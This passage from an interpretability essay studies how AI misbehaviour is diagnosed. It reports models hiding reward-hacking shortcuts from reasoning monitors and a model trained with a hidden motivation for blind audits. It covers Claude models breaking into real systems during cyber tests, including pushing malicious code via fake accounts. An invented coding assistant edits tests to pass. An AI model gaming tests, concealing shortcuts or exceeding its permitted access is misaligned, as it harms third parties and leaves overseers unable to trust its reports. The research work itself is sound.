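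This doesn't establish that the two faults have one cause. A feature for extreme language might exaggerate whatever a model was about to write, and a grader would object to both an extreme endorsement and an extreme threat. It would help to know how suppressing the feature affects responses to ordinary requests, such as one for a forceful but legitimate political speech. Suppression could harm those responses too, just as the attempt to correct signs in determinants removed the correct minus signs along with the mistaken ones.

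### Fewer words about shortcuts, more shortcuts

The mention of a "bad boy" in the model's written reasoning was a good clue for the OpenAI researchers, but training can remove such clues without removing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

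If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, judging by the signs in its solutions, 126 at the end, unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the penalty had eliminated more than half of the shortcuts, when shortcuts had increased by a quarter.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them, though with so few runs the size of the effect is uncertain. To find out whether a model takes shortcuts, one has to inspect its solutions.

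Written reasoning may become less informative even without such accidents. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motivation

An audit is harder when nobody tells the auditor what is wrong. For a blind audit in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits. The model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. The auditor had to name the single motivation behind all of these habits. Some interpretability tools made this possible by helping the auditor trace the habits back to the training data. An auditor of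 a real model might not have that data, or might not be able to trace the behaviour to particular examples.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder version in which the auditor, an AI agent, had no access to the training data. The auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with a new tool that turns internal activity into text, and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools.

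Judged by behaviour, the bad habits seemed unrelated, but the internal evidence sometimes revealed what they had in common. The auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Winning also required only naming the motivation, not changing it, so the game doesn't show that altering the relevant activity would have stopped the habits. Instead, the researchers could check the auditor's answer against a known one, because they had put the motivation there themselves. Investigators of natural misbehaviour don't have a known answer to check against.

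*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for recovering the numbers closely, but doesn't directly reward true statements. After training, the recovered numbers account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

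In a natural case, the tool helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. One message that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word had not triggered the Russian. According to the tool's text, the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. That led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The model had learned the wrong lesson from those examples and applied it to a clear request.

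Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the text describes activity that the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the tool's text to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited text back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

The text can be wrong. In one example, it quoted a sentence about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The theme is usually right even when some details are invented, and a statement that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. An invented motive is harder to catch than an invented quotation, which can be checked against the prompt. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for each position it reads.

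Even so, Anthropic reports using it to audit new models before release, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are better suited to suggesting causes that other methods can test. Alternatives are developing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved way of reading concepts from a model's middle layers, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

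### Break-ins during security tests

Recent incidents show how much the cause of a bad action can matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

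The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) also investigated, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no harm resulted.

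All these acts were attacks on systems outside the test, but a false belief explains some of them better than others. A model that attacks a real server after reading that everything is simulated may be attempting the task it was given on the wrong system. One could test this by correcting that statement in its instructions and rerunning the model on a safe copy of the same systems. A configuration mistake can't explain the AISI case, although the model might still have mistaken real people for part of the exercise.

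Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents known by August to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. These two faults are descriptions of conduct, so we can't tell from them whether, for example, the model recognised that its targets were real and carried on, or never took the evidence into account.

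Good behaviour can be equally hard to explain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. Training may have improved them, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. The second possibility is realistic, because Anthropic found signs of such recognition in an earlier test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. These signs appeared in 16% of the texts produced from Claude's internal activity, though Claude never mentioned being tested. In ordinary conversations the figure was below 1%.

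### An invented case, from symptom to repair

The coding assistant that rewrites its tests can illustrate a full investigation, though the example and its figures are invented. The assistant's prompt describes it as "a scrappy engineer who ships fast", and after every change its screen shows how many tests passed. The researchers have found the decisive step, where it chooses whether to edit the program or the tests. For simplicity, these are the only two options, and the assistant picks one at random according to their probabilities.

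They begin with four possible causes, which are a misread request, the character in the prompt, a bug too hard for the assistant, and a habit of raising the score. Then they change one thing at a time and measure the margin, here the logit for editing the program minus the logit for editing the tests:

| Change | Margin | Chance of editing the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.85 | 70% |
| Request adds "leave the tests alone" | −0.60 | 65% |
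| Description of the character removed | −0.80 | 69% |
| Easier bug | −0.70 | 67% |
| Test score replaced by a clock | 1.40 | 20% |

Measuring the margin is more precise than counting bad actions. With 200 runs, the standard error of a 70% rate is about 3 percentage points, so counting could easily miss the differences between the first four rows. The researchers would still have to repeat the comparison on other tasks and combine some changes, because the character might matter only when a score is visible.

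The score makes by far the largest difference. As with paying people for "C" answers, the comparison is useful only if nothing else changes with the score, so the clock takes up the same number of tokens. The result still has two possible explanations. The assistant may have learned to raise scores, or it may read the display as a second request, to raise the number by any means.

A probe can help separate them. The researchers train it on other tasks, in which users wanted either the program or the tests changed, and check it on requests with new wording. In the failing case, it gives a probability of 0.96 that the user wants the program changed, whether the screen shows a score or a clock. So the assistant's activity represents the request correctly, though the assistant may not use this information. In a copy of the model saved before it was trained with rewards, replacing the score with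 the clock moves the margin by only 0.1, which points to a habit learned from the rewards.

Next, the researchers patch the activity at the clock's tokens, in one middle layer, into the same positions of a run with the score. This raises the margin from −0.85 to 1.10, which is 87% of the full difference between the two runs. Patching in the other direction lowers the margin from 1.40 to −0.30, or 76% of the difference. Patching the same number of tokens in the description of the bug has almost no effect. The first patch moves the margin past zero, so that the assistant chooses the program with a probability of 75%, whereas general damage would have pushed the margin only towards zero. This is therefore a competition error, in which the assistant had support for the right action but the score outweighed it. A failed patch would have been less informative, as the unsuccessful corrections in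 medical triage showed.

They consider two repairs. One subtracts the direction in the assistant's activity that represents the score. The other retrains the assistant with rewards that depend on separate tests, which it cannot edit. They try both on new tasks, including some in which the user does want the tests changed:

| Result on new tasks | No repair | Direction subtracted | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
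| Wrongly edits the tests | 41% | 9% | 6% |
| Writes the expected answers into the program | 5% | 24% | 7% |
| Really repairs the program | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| Edits the tests when asked to | 94% | 58% | 92% |

Subtracting the direction caused two problems that retraining largely avoided, although the two repairs look about equally good in the first row. The assistant became worse at editing tests when it should, and much of the cheating moved to another shortcut, in which the program prints the answers that the tests expect. The researchers judge this by the files the assistant changed, not by what it wrote about them, because the rewards may also have changed how openly it discusses shortcuts.

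The retrained assistant still wrongly edits the tests in 6% of tasks. Some of these edits may happen because the assistant misreads the request, a cause that the stronger habit had hidden, so the researchers should return to their list of causes before training it further.
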